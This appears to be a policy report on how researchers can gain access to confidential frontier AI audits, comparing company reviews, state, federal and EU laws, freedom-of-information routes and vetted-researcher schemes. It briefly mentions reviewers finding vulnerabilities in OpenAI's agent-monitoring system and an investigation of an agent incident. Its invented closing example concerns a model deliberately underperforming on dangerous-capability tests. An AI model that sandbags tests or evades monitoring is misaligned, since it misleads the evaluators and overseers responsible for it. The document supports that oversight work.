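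METR wrote all of these reviews, so it knows Anthropic's reports well and can probably spot changes between them more easily than a newcomer. But any blind spot it has will recur each time, and the public has no way to find it. A review by a second outside reader, chosen by someone other than Anthropic, would be a better check than another by METR.

### Different terms at OpenAI in the same summer

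Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reported on the Hugging Face incident after working at OpenAI's offices for six days. Reuters reports that the original plan was for two days. The investigators noticed gaps in the data and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last of their three visits. If they had kept to the two-day plan, the public would have read a report based on less evidence, perhaps without knowing it.

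The investigators worked through seven questions, all agreed beforehand, and could not query the main model involved (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*). MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* adds that the scope, agreed with OpenAI on 29 July, excluded how the behaviour arose in training and how to address it. OpenAI discussed training in its own post on the day the investigators published, so outsiders can read the company's account but have no independent one.

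An unredacted copy of the report would not fill this gap. METR has since described what a thorough independent investigation would need, which The Decoder lists as the ability to run all the models involved, complete transcripts or environments, interviews with staff, and automated searches of the training data. A researcher with questions about causes should ask for an investigation with that kind of access before asking for a fuller copy of this report.

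OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information. Wijk and colleagues state at the top of their report that, except where noted, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". This is useful and more than readers of many evaluations get, but OpenAI may still have made unmarked redactions that the investigators considered unimportant. Anthropic, by contrast, had marked every redaction in its risk report.

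For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR let the participating companies redact or anonymise their non-public information. It noted redactions explicitly only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it called "a subjective judgment call". It acknowledged that companies had removed a number of interesting details that supported its key claims. Readers might have considered some of those details important if they had seen them.

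Companies in that exercise could also withdraw silently at any point before they approved the use of their non-public information. A statement about redactions wouldn't reveal such a withdrawal, because the report would have no text on that company to redact.

The Hugging Face investigators also disclosed that they edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's feedback. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. Neither these edits nor their admitted caution about deterring developers counts as redaction. An author who softens a sentence before the developer asks has no removed passage to declare. Because the investigators disclosed their caution, readers know to allow for such softening, although they can't tell which sentences it affected.

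The pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring overlapped with this work. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, and the devices they used never left the building. OpenAI received their full 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended.

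There are good reasons to keep much of that report confidential. A detailed account of how a company monitors its AI agents could help someone evade that monitoring, and the reviewers had agreed to the short public version. UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, citing CNBC, reports that the reviewers said the pilot was not meant to give the public full transparency about the system. It was partly a trial of what deep access for outsiders might look like.

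Security is a weaker reason to stop the reviewers from mentioning redactions. An attacker would learn almost nothing from the sentence "OpenAI removed material that affects our conclusions." When the reviewers can't say this, readers of the summary can't tell whether a detail is missing because the reviewers chose to omit it, because they had agreed to omit it, or because OpenAI removed it. OpenAI may have removed very little, but readers couldn't tell from the summary if it had removed a lot.

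OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed the problems affecting its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified this. A specialist with the full report could at least work out what a proper fix would have to include, while outsiders can learn from the summary only that OpenAI says it has made one.

The difference in terms probably comes from the purpose of each review. OpenAI's general policy and the auditors' reputation can't easily explain it, since the developer and the two nonprofits were the same in both reviews and the dates overlapped. Hugging Face had already disclosed the incident, another company had suffered from it, and people wanted an outside account, whereas nobody was waiting for a report on the monitoring system. If purpose does explain the difference, researchers should expect the least disclosure from routine reviews of internal systems, about which they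 also have the fewest other sources. OpenAI gave Apollo Research more generous terms on redactions in November, which suggests that this can change.

### A published method without a published result

AVERI's pilot addressed how to keep test questions out of a developer's training data. An auditor that tests a model through an API has to send the developer its questions. The auditor could avoid this by running the model itself, but developers almost never hand over the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Google DeepMind (2026) presented the pilot as a way to keep the questions secret, so that developers cannot train later models on them.

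The partners used a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner cannot read. As MINT Lab describes it, both sides first approved the code that would run there. The hardware then confirmed that it was running the approved code, and Google's model and AVERI's questions entered the enclave encrypted. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes the software that managed these steps. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a separate evaluation with its own private questions.

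Google received a confidential report from AVERI with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures. The public received a joint technical report by thirty authors, plus accounts by AVERI and Google DeepMind, all of which describe the method quite openly. According to the technical report, the partners could not inspect all of the code, and Google's own services helped verify the enclave, so an auditor still has to trust Google to some extent. None of the published accounts gives a safety score for the model.

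The missing score probably matters little. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the fastest and cheapest of its family, which had been generally available for a year. A small run may also not support a meaningful score, which would be a decent reason not to publish one. But *Frontier AI Auditing*, whose lead author is AVERI's founder, Miles Brundage, says the public should learn an audit's conclusions. AVERI needn't be held to that standard in a pilot that was testing a method. If Google used the same arrangement to audit a current flagship model, it would be much harder to accept publishing the method but keeping the result confidential.

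The technology doesn't require the result to stay secret. The enclave protects the questions and the weights, and a total score reveals neither. The parties decide in advance who receives the output, so they could name a regulator or a group of approved researchers alongside the developer. According to the technical report, the computing overhead is under 5%, and the main expense is legal agreements and code review. Adding recipients would require more legal work but little technical change.

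AVERI told outsiders more about its funding than auditors usually do. Brundage said publicly that AVERI took no compensation for the pilot. AVERI has a policy of refusing cash from frontier AI companies and their executives, but it accepts API credits from several of the companies, including Google DeepMind. Staufer and colleagues found almost no information about funding in the evaluation reports they examined.

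The pilot also used software as a trusted reader. Google did not want to show AVERI the trade secrets in the code that runs its model, and AVERI needed to know that this code would not leak AVERI's questions. The software was designed to check that the hidden sections can call only functions from an approved list, none of which can reach the network, so that an auditor can approve code without reading it. Google's model proved too complicated to fit the scheme completely, and AVERI accepted some code without this check. Even a perfect version would be hard to extend to audit reports, because somebody has to read a hidden paragraph to judge whether it weakens a safety claim.

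## What the law requires to be published or disclosed

The reviews described so far took place because a developer agreed to them. In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The state's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires the developer to publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report. The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would do the same nationally.

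California, New York and the European Union have laws on frontier AI that require other disclosures, and six companies have made voluntary promises in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The EU's Digital Services Act has already made large online platforms publish audit reports, though it isn't specifically about frontier AI.

None of these texts gives an independent researcher a right to read more of an audit report than the general public can.

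| | Does it require an outside audit? | Who receives the report | What the public gets | What the company may withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | The developer; state officials get the redacted copy | A summary and the redacted report, within 30 days | Trade secrets, and details that would harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security |
| California SB 53 | No | Nobody, as there is no audit | The developer's safety framework and a report on each new model | Much the same as in Illinois |
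| New York's RAISE Act | No | Nobody, as there is no audit | The developer's own safety disclosures | Much the same as in Illinois |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | No, but the Code expects outside evaluation of many high-risk models | The EU's AI Office, as part of a Model Report | In some cases, a summary of the Model Report | Sensitive commercial information, and details that would weaken safeguards |
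| FRONTIER Act: yearly audit (bill) | Yes, for large developers | The developer; the Commerce Department gets an unredacted copy | A summary and the redacted report, within 30 days | As in Illinois, plus the developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms" |
| FRONTIER Act: six-monthly assessment (bill) | Yes, for very large developers | The Commerce Department and the developer, at the same time | A summary and the redacted report, within 30 days | As for the yearly audit, plus private personal information |
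| White House Accord (voluntary) | The companies have promised one | A committee of the company's board | Nothing specified | Everything |
| EU Digital Services Act | Yes, every year for the largest platforms | The platform, then the European Commission and a national regulator | The redacted report and the platform's response, within three months | Confidential information, and details that would harm security or users |

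### Illinois

SB 315's audit rule applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The law takes effect in January 2027 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The audit duty starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later, so researchers can't expect a report under this law before 2028.

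The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law, which mainly requires it to publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new model, and make no materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk of a single incident in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one of a few listed ways. The auditor doesn't have to test any model. If a developer promised to test whether its model can help build a biological weapon, the audit report should show whether it did so, but may contain little about how well the model performed.

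The law is more helpful on facts about the audit itself. Every report must list the people involved, their conflicts of interest, the method and the kind of information the auditor reviewed. Staufer and colleagues found that published evaluations included the least information on similar subjects. The permitted grounds for redaction would rarely cover a conflict of interest.

Those grounds are also narrower than the confidentiality clauses in OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts. In Illinois, a redaction must be necessary to protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The phrase "confidential business information" appears in the provision that lets developers impose security rules on auditors, but not in the list of grounds for redaction. A record of a dispute between executives over a launch date might well be confidential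 business information without being a trade secret, so on a plain reading the developer would have to leave it in. No court has ruled on this yet. The developer must also describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as it can without revealing what the redaction protects.

The law's weak point is enforcement, because the officials who enforce its redaction rules would normally have to judge a redaction by the developer's description of it. The state's emergency management agency and its attorney general receive the redacted report, and if they ask the developer for access, they still get a redacted version. An earlier Illinois bill, HB 3506, would have let the attorney general see the unredacted text, according to a 2025 memo, *AI Audits*.

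If a developer fails to publish a compliant report, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and could presumably demand the full text as evidence. A researcher can complain to the attorney general but cannot sue, because the law creates no private right of action. The auditor is also unlikely to share the full report on request, since the developer may require the auditor to keep information confidential, copy nothing and work on the developer's premises.

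### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely on developers' own disclosures, as Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains. Drafts of both bills would have required yearly audits, according to *AI Audits*. SB 53's audits would have started in 2030, with a summary for the attorney general, but an amendment in September 2025 removed them. The RAISE Act's sponsors dropped its audit requirement in a later version. The memo argues that removing the audits made the bills easier to implement and less risky for trade secrets, but left nobody outside the company to confirm that it follows its own safety protocol.

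When a large developer releases a new frontier model, SB 53 requires it to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, including the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Researchers can use this summary to find out whether an outside evaluation exists and then ask for the report, but the developer doesn't have to publish or share it.

SB 53 also requires developers to report certain safety incidents to the state, but it defines them narrowly. Goyal and colleagues point out that the Hugging Face incident did not have to be reported, because the law's definition centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. Even if the incident had been reported, the public could not have read the report, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law.

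Two other California bills deal with auditors more directly. As first proposed in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers' safety practices. Certification would have been voluntary and would have given developers some protection in lawsuits over harm from their models. The bill dealt far more with liability than with publication, and it would not have given researchers a right to see the certifier's file.

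AB 1405, in its 2025 form, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report auditor misconduct. Such a register would help readers check who an auditor is, which matters when the audit evidence is hidden, but it would not give anyone access to the reports. Neither bill had made frontier audits compulsory by July 2026, when Illinois became the first state to do so.

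### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. It doesn't require an outside audit of these models. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that details how developers can meet the Act's requirements, and it accepts the code as a way to show compliance. *AI Audits* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the companies that had signed by September 2025, while xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security.

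Under the safety chapter, a developer sends the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a Model Report on the risks it found and how it dealt with them. The developer must also have qualified outside evaluators test the model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the developer has searched for suitable evaluators and found none. The Model Report must include any available reports from these evaluators and from outside security reviewers, or explain why there are none. The AI Office may therefore have the full text of an outside evaluation that the public doesn't know exists.

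The public is entitled to much less. A signatory publishes a summary of its Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary should describe the risk assessment results and the safeguards at a high level, and the signatory may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would make the safeguards less effective. The Code doesn't require the summary to include the outside evaluator's findings verbatim. Article 78 of the AI Act also requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information they receive.

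The Code's arrangement is better for regulators than the one in Illinois, because the AI Office can read material that Illinois officials would see only in redacted form. It is worse for researchers, because a developer that follows the Code can publish its own summary, while an Illinois developer must publish the auditor's report with redactions.

### The FRONTIER Act

Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House on 23 July 2026. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no action beyond the bill's referral to two committees. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current two-year term ends in early January 2027. The text is still worth reading because it is the most detailed attempt so far to settle who sees a frontier audit, and a later bill could reuse it.

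One of the bill's two kinds of review is a yearly audit of whether large developers follow their own safety frameworks. It would apply to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. The wording is very close to that of the Illinois law. The main improvement is that a developer that redacts its published report would have to send an unredacted copy to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

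Very large developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization". This organization would judge whether the company's safeguards are adequate, a much broader task than checking that the company did what it promised. It would report at least every six months and send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes before the government had seen the text. The report would have to describe any material limits on the assessor's access.

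Redactions to these assessments would be subject to the strongest check in any legal text discussed here. If the Under Secretary, the US attorney general or a participating state attorney general thinks a redaction is too broad, the Under Secretary must review it within 30 days and may read the full report in private. Researchers can't request a review themselves, but they could try to persuade a state attorney general to request one, basing their argument on the developer's published description of the redaction.

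The developer must tell the assessor what it will do about each recommendation in the report, and the assessor gives an opinion on whether that is enough. Both go to the government in some form, but the bill doesn't require the developer to publish either, which is a serious gap. The bill would give officials, but not researchers, the kind of company response that the Belfer Center team mostly could not find on the public record.

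The duty to publish covers only the regular reports, so corrections can also go unpublished. If the assessor learns that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it must report this to the Under Secretary and the developer within seven days. Suppose a company publishes a reassuring assessment in January and the assessor withdraws its main conclusion in February. The public might not find out until the next regular report in July. A short amendment could fix this by requiring the company to put a notice beside the original report, even if the reasons have to stay confidential.

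### The White House Accord

President Trump and senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the Accord on 29 September 2026. It creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies promise internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent directors. The committee will "oversee and receive reports from" the auditors, according to the clause quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

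Only that clause names a reader for the reports. The four commitments don't require a company to publish a report or a summary, send one to the government, or say what it has withheld. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord also doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method. Even if companies did publish their reports, they might therefore be hard to compare.

On 3 December, the companies undertook to hire an external auditor by the end of the year, and they will aim for the board committees to meet by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that the president called the approach corporate "self-policing". The Accord could still lead to more audits, and some companies may choose to publish them. It also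 says "it may make sense" to turn the commitments into law later. If that happens, a duty to publish audit reports would be the most valuable addition for researchers.

### Published audits under the Digital Services Act

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" on the company's compliance, and recommends changes unless the opinion is "positive". The company then has a month to explain in writing how it will carry out the recommendations, or why it won't.

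Article 42 requires the company to publish the audit report, this response and its own assessment of the risks its service creates within three months of receiving the audit. It may remove confidential information and anything that could weaken the service's security, undermine public security or harm users. If it does, it must give the Commission and the national regulator the complete reports and its reasons for each removal, so they can check the redactions against the original. The company has to give these reasons only to the regulators, whereas Illinois developers will have to include theirs in the published text.

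Platforms including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube published the first large group of reports in late November 2024, and new ones have followed each year. Accounting and consulting firms did most of the audits. The reports are long and generally go through the law duty by duty, so readers can compare how different auditors handled the same duty at different companies. No comparable set of reports exists for frontier AI.

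People who study platforms have been less happy with the content. They commonly criticize auditors in the first round for often relying on the company's own definitions of vague legal terms such as "timely" or "reasonable", so a positive opinion may mean only that the company met a standard it had helped to set. Some auditors also declined to give an opinion on duties the Commission was already investigating. That is understandable, because they could have contradicted the regulator, but it left gaps on some of the subjects outsiders most wanted to read about.

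Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but few exist for frontier AI. Publishing audit reports at least lets outsiders notice when an auditor has borrowed its benchmark from the company, which they could not tell from a one-page summary.

The platform rules require companies to publish a response to the audit, so readers can compare what the auditor recommended with what the company says it did. American lawmakers could easily copy this advantage. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act also gives vetted researchers access to some platform data for studying risks, but it doesn't entitle them to the unredacted audit.

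### Freedom of information requests

A freedom of information request covers only documents that a public body holds. METR, Apollo Research and OpenAI are private organisations, so a researcher can't use such a request to get a report that only they have. Most of the full reports described earlier seem to be held only by private organisations.

In Illinois, a public records request for the unredacted report would probably fail, because the state may never receive the report and the law exempts it from disclosure if it does. The exemption also covers the auditor's work papers and notes, and developers' assessments of risk from models they use internally. It has no public interest test, so arguing that the public urgently needs the information would not help. A request could yield only the redacted report, which is already on the developer's website.

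The federal Freedom of Information Act is a little more flexible. Its Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that a company has given the government. Under a 2019 Supreme Court decision, information counts as confidential at least when the company customarily keeps it private and supplied it under an assurance of privacy. Most of a frontier audit would meet those conditions. Other exemptions cover classified material and information that another statute protects from disclosure. But an agency must release whatever parts of a record it can reasonably separate from the exempt material, and a requester who thinks the agency has withheld too much can appeal and then sue.

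The FRONTIER Act would exempt the six-monthly assessments from the Freedom of Information Act entirely. The section on yearly audits has no matching exemption, even though the Under Secretary would receive unredacted copies of the audit reports. A researcher could therefore request a report, and the government would have to justify each omission under the ordinary rules. Trade secrets would stay hidden, but the developer wouldn't control the review of its other redactions. The missing exemption may be a drafting oversight, and if the bill moves forward, companies will have a reason to ask for one.

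Researchers can also have trouble finding out what to ask for. The federal government has a voluntary scheme for reviewing frontier models, based on a June 2026 executive order. In August, Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported that the government was not publishing the scheme's rules. A month later, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to release them. Without the rules, an outsider can't easily tell what documents the reviews produce or which agency keeps them.

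In the EU, a 2001 regulation lets citizens and residents request documents from the Commission, including those sent by companies. The Commission can refuse if disclosure would harm commercial interests or the purpose of an inspection, investigation or audit, unless there is an overriding public interest. It can also refuse on grounds of public security, with no such override. Several of these grounds would apply to a request for an outside evaluation attached to a Model Report. A researcher could still argue for the public-interest override, which Illinois law lacks, particularly if the evaluation concerns a danger the company has not disclosed.

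Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, often before release, is subject to the UK's Freedom of Information Act, so anyone in the world can request information from it. The institute can withhold information under exemptions for national security, commercial interests and information it received in confidence. It has to weigh the public interest before using the first two exemptions, but a developer that shared an unreleased model under a confidentiality agreement would have a strong case for secrecy.

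Requests for records about a report are more likely to succeed than requests for the report itself. A researcher could ask how many evaluations an agency holds, which developers they cover, when the agency received them and what terms it agreed to for publishing them. Agencies may refuse some of this too, but it is harder to argue that a date or a title is a trade secret. The answers would show which reports exist, so the researcher could then ask a developer for access to a specific one.

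## Pre-negotiated access for approved researchers

Under pre-negotiated access, a developer and its auditor agree before the audit starts that approved researchers may read the full report on fixed terms. A researcher applies to a body other than the developer, signs a standard agreement, reads the report in a controlled place and takes away notes that staff have checked. That body also checks the researcher's draft for confidential material before publication.

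No developer or auditor appears to have announced a scheme for giving approved researchers pre-negotiated access to frontier audit reports, so it is still a proposal. Most of its parts are in use elsewhere. Software companies show security audits to their customers, EU law lets regulators approve researchers to study large platforms' internal data, and statistics offices let accredited researchers work with confidential records.

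### Why the audit contract has to provide for it

A developer's consent to share the report with researchers is easier to get before the audit contract is signed, when neither side knows whether the findings will be favorable and the developer still wants the auditor to do the work. After the audit, the developer knows what the report says and has less to gain from agreeing.

A late request also affects people who relied on the original terms. An engineer may have spoken frankly because only the auditor and the board would read the report. Someone would have to ask the engineer for permission again or remove the passage. If the auditor knows from the start that researchers will read the report, it can put training details and live test questions in separate annexes and write a main text that makes sense without them.

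The clause should give a third party, such as a data archive or a university consortium, the right to admit readers. An auditor with that right might be reluctant to admit a critic if it hoped for another contract. The clause should also cover later corrections to the report and remain in force after the contract ends. A university team isn't a party to the audit contract, so in many legal systems it could enforce the clause only if the contract allowed it to.

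An auditor might worry that it would lose the job by asking for all this. If evaluators put the clause into a shared standard such as AEF-1, no auditor would have to ask for it alone.

### Security reports under a non-disclosure agreement

Business customers often want evidence that a software supplier protects their data. In the United States, an accounting firm can examine the supplier's controls and issue a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) report, following standards from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls are well designed on a given date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months, and lists the auditor's tests and results, including failures.

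A SOC 2 report is restricted to the supplier, its customers and prospective customers, business partners, and regulators who know enough to understand it. Suppliers commonly put the report on a web portal, where customers can download it after accepting a non-disclosure agreement. Anyone may read a SOC 3 report, which covers similar material but leaves out the detailed tests and results.

OpenAI and Anthropic already offer SOC 2 reports on their commercial services through such portals. Since they have the software and legal text for showing a confidential audit to many outsiders, controlled disclosure is hard to dismiss as impractical. The portals would be too lax for most frontier audits, though, because a leaked frontier audit might explain how to get past a safeguard. That is more dangerous than the kind of lapse a leaked SOC 2 report might reveal, such as a late review of staff passwords.

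The bigger problem for researchers is that the non-disclosure agreement forbids them to publish what they read. A customer can use a SOC 2 report to decide whether to buy something without telling anyone else what the report contains. But if a researcher can't publish anything about an audit report, nobody else benefits from the access.

### Regulators as gatekeepers: Article 40

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers two ways to get data from very large online platforms and search engines. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, by Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, explains that researchers apply directly to the company for public data, such as posts, but a national regulator must vet them before they can get internal data. Coimisiún na Meán handles most of the vetting requests because most of the large platforms have their EU base in Ireland.

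The route to internal data is the closest existing model for reading confidential audits. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025) fills in the details of the procedure:

1. The researchers apply through an EU web portal. They must belong to a research organisation, declare their independence from relevant commercial interests, disclose their funding, explain why they need the data and how they will protect it, and promise to publish their results free of charge.
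2. The regulator in the platform's country has 80 working days, about 16 weeks, to send the platform a formal request or tell the researchers why it won't. It can take longer if it gives reasons.
3. The regulator sets the conditions of access. It can require a non-disclosure agreement, or a secure computing environment that the data never leaves.
4. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It can argue only that it doesn't have the data, or that access would create significant vulnerabilities in its security or its protection of confidential information. The regulator decides within another 15 days.
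5. A platform that disagrees can ask for mediation, at its own expense, for up to 40 working days. The regulator may decline to take part, and its decision stands if mediation fails. The platform can also go to court.

Several of these rules would suit audit reports. The European Commission says that commercial considerations are a reason to change how researchers get access, for instance by adding security conditions, but do not automatically justify refusing it. Platforms cannot hinder the research by adding their own rules on storage, deletion or analytical tools. They must also publish catalogues of the internal data they hold. A similar catalogue of audit reports could list each report's date, subject, model version and length without revealing any findings.

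The results so far are poor. The portal opened on 28 October 2025. Goanta and Iamnitchi applied that day with a colleague for TikTok data on paid political content, as they describe in *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026). All three worked at Dutch universities, and two had taken part in a pilot on implementing Article 40. In February 2026 the Irish regulator turned them down on five of seven points. They hadn't even proved that they were eligible researchers, because their documents weren't in an official language of the deciding authority.

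Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). The next day, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported that no researcher had yet obtained access. There were still no approvals in mid-September, according to notes on a conference talk by the social scientist Katrin Weller, published in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026).

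A new office applying a new law will be careful, and platform data raises privacy problems that an audit report mostly wouldn't. But a dispute that took the full time allowed at every stage, including mediation, would last more than seven months from application to decision. By then, a frontier developer might have replaced the model that the report describes.

Under the public-data route, the company decides on researchers' requests, and X accepted only 4.7% of them, according to *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026). In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, €40 million of it for failures on researchers' access, according to *Why Better Platform Data Won't Show Regulators What They Need to See* (Stravato Emes, 2026). The Commission counted processing times of more than two months as undue delay, according to *Digital Services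 Act*, an article on netzpolitik.org. The regulators' own time limit for internal data, which is harder to assess, is nearly twice as long.

Researchers can also enforce the public-data route in court. In February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give the nonprofit Democracy Reporting International access to public data ahead of the Hungarian elections. The group had lost an earlier case against X because it waited too long to sue. A contractual scheme would have no regulator that could impose fines and no statutory right that researchers could enforce in court, so the contract would have to provide its own remedies.

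Article 40 may soon apply to some of OpenAI's data. The Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, and *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) says that its search function now falls under the rules on audits and data access. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*. A researcher could try requesting an outside evaluation of the model behind the search function, because the regulation's examples of data to request include tests of new features before release. Nobody knows whether a regulator would approve such a request. Researchers almost certainly could not get a report on a model that OpenAI uses only internally.

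### Secure rooms and the Five Safes

National statistics offices have let outsiders work with confidential records on people and businesses for decades. Many follow the "Five Safes", a set of questions that Britain's Office for National Statistics developed in the early 2000s:

- **Safe people:** has the researcher had training, and will they respect the rules?
- **Safe projects:** is this a proper use of the data?
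- **Safe settings:** does the room or computer system prevent copying?
- **Safe data:** has the office removed details the project doesn't need?
- **Safe outputs:** could anyone identify a person or company from the results?

In Britain, researchers take a course and pass a test to gain accreditation, which lasts five years. They apply separately for each project. They analyse the data in a secure room or over a secure connection, and staff check tables and charts before releasing them. Unlawfully disclosing personal information is punishable by up to two years in prison.

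The French system shows that this kind of access can work on a large scale. One committee handles almost 750 requests a year for 579 administrative data sources, so researchers don't have to approach each data holder separately, according to Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS : l'Europe force l'ouverture des données, leur exploitation reste verrouillée*. The committee is now considering broader authorisations, with ongoing checks on how researchers use the data.

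Approving researchers separately from their projects would save a lot of time, because a specialist who wanted to read four audit reports over two years would go through the background check only once. The output check would be harder to adapt to audit reports. Staff can check a table with fairly mechanical rules, such as removing cells that describe only a few people, but they have no such rule for a paragraph about how a company trains its models. The checker would need to understand the subject, and even then a researcher could remember an idea after leaving. Reading rooms work best for material whose danger lies in details that are hard to memorise, such as long test sets, code or exact attack prompts.

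### Which security measures a reader needs

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) sets out security measures for outsiders who test models. The paper comes from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, was supported by Google and draws on discussions with 39 experts. It covers access to models and the material around them, so applying it to someone who only reads a report requires some inference.

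The paper rates the risks of several kinds of access. It rates evaluation data and results as high risk only for accidental exposure, and as medium risk for stolen login details and for helping someone reconstruct a model's capabilities or bypass its safeguards. Overall, it places evaluation results, along with ordinary querying of a model, among the lowest-risk kinds of access. It rates training data, which in the paper includes training methods, as high risk for both accidental exposure and reconstructing capabilities.

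The ratings are expert judgements that Hurel and colleagues call indicative, but they support treating the parts of a report differently. Vetted researchers could read the test results under fairly light rules, while an annex on training methods would need stricter ones. If carelessness is the main danger, a short security course and a computer that can't export files may do more good than months of background checks.

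Many of the paper's other controls would also suit readers: individual logins with two-step verification, session logs, access that expires automatically, and a duty to report a breach. Limits on queries or fine-tuning would be irrelevant because readers have no access to the model. The "need-to-know" principle works when an evaluator has a defined task, but a researcher checking an auditor's reasoning may not know which pages matter until they have read them. Readers should therefore get the whole main text by default, and the need-to-know test should apply only to annexes.

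### One request from start to finish

Suppose a machine-learning researcher, a statistician and a doctoral student at a mid-sized university want to read an audit report. According to its public summary, the developer's model "rarely" underperforms on purpose in tests for dangerous abilities, and the team wants to know what "rarely" means. This example is invented, including all the figures below.

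**Eligibility.** The team finds the 142-page report in a public catalogue and applies with a two-page project plan, a letter from the university and a statement of funding and interests. An access panel at a national data archive reviews the application. Its members are two academics, a security specialist and a former auditor, none of whom works for the developer. The panel has three weeks to decide whether the applicants are competent, independent and asking a real research question. It approves all three applicants but bars the student from any annex on training because he recently had a paid internship at a rival developer.

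The developer then has two weeks to raise concerns about a person or a passage. It can ask for stricter conditions but can't refuse the request. In this case, it asks the panel to withhold a 12-page annex on training methods from the whole team, which would leave 130 pages. The panel agrees because the team's question is about scoring, and it tells the team what the annex covers.

Each team member and the university sign the standard agreement. Nobody negotiates it, but the university's lawyers still take two weeks to read it. The team promises not to disclose confidential details, and in return gets an explicit right to publish conclusions, including criticism of the auditor or the developer. The agreement also lets members continue their own research on the same subject. Without that clause, a developer could later claim that the members got any similar ideas from the report.

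In week eight, the team spends four days in the archive's secure room, using an offline computer with ordinary statistical software and the auditor's scoring data for 600 test runs. The statistician finds that the auditor counted a run as deliberate underperformance only if two graders agreed, which happened in nine runs, or 1.5%. If one grader's suspicion is enough, the number rises to 36, or 6%.

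The members type 18 pages of notes on the same computer. A checker, who has a week to review them, removes two paragraphs that reproduce a working attack prompt and releases the rest. The full notes stay in the room in case the team has to come back.

The team takes six weeks to write its paper. The panel and the developer then have four weeks to check it for confidential information before publication. If the developer doesn't reply in time, the team may treat that as consent. The developer objects to the name of an unreleased model, the figures of nine and 36, and a sentence calling the public summary misleading. The panel removes the name but keeps the sentence, because it is an opinion and reveals nothing confidential. It also keeps the figures, because an attacker couldn't use them.

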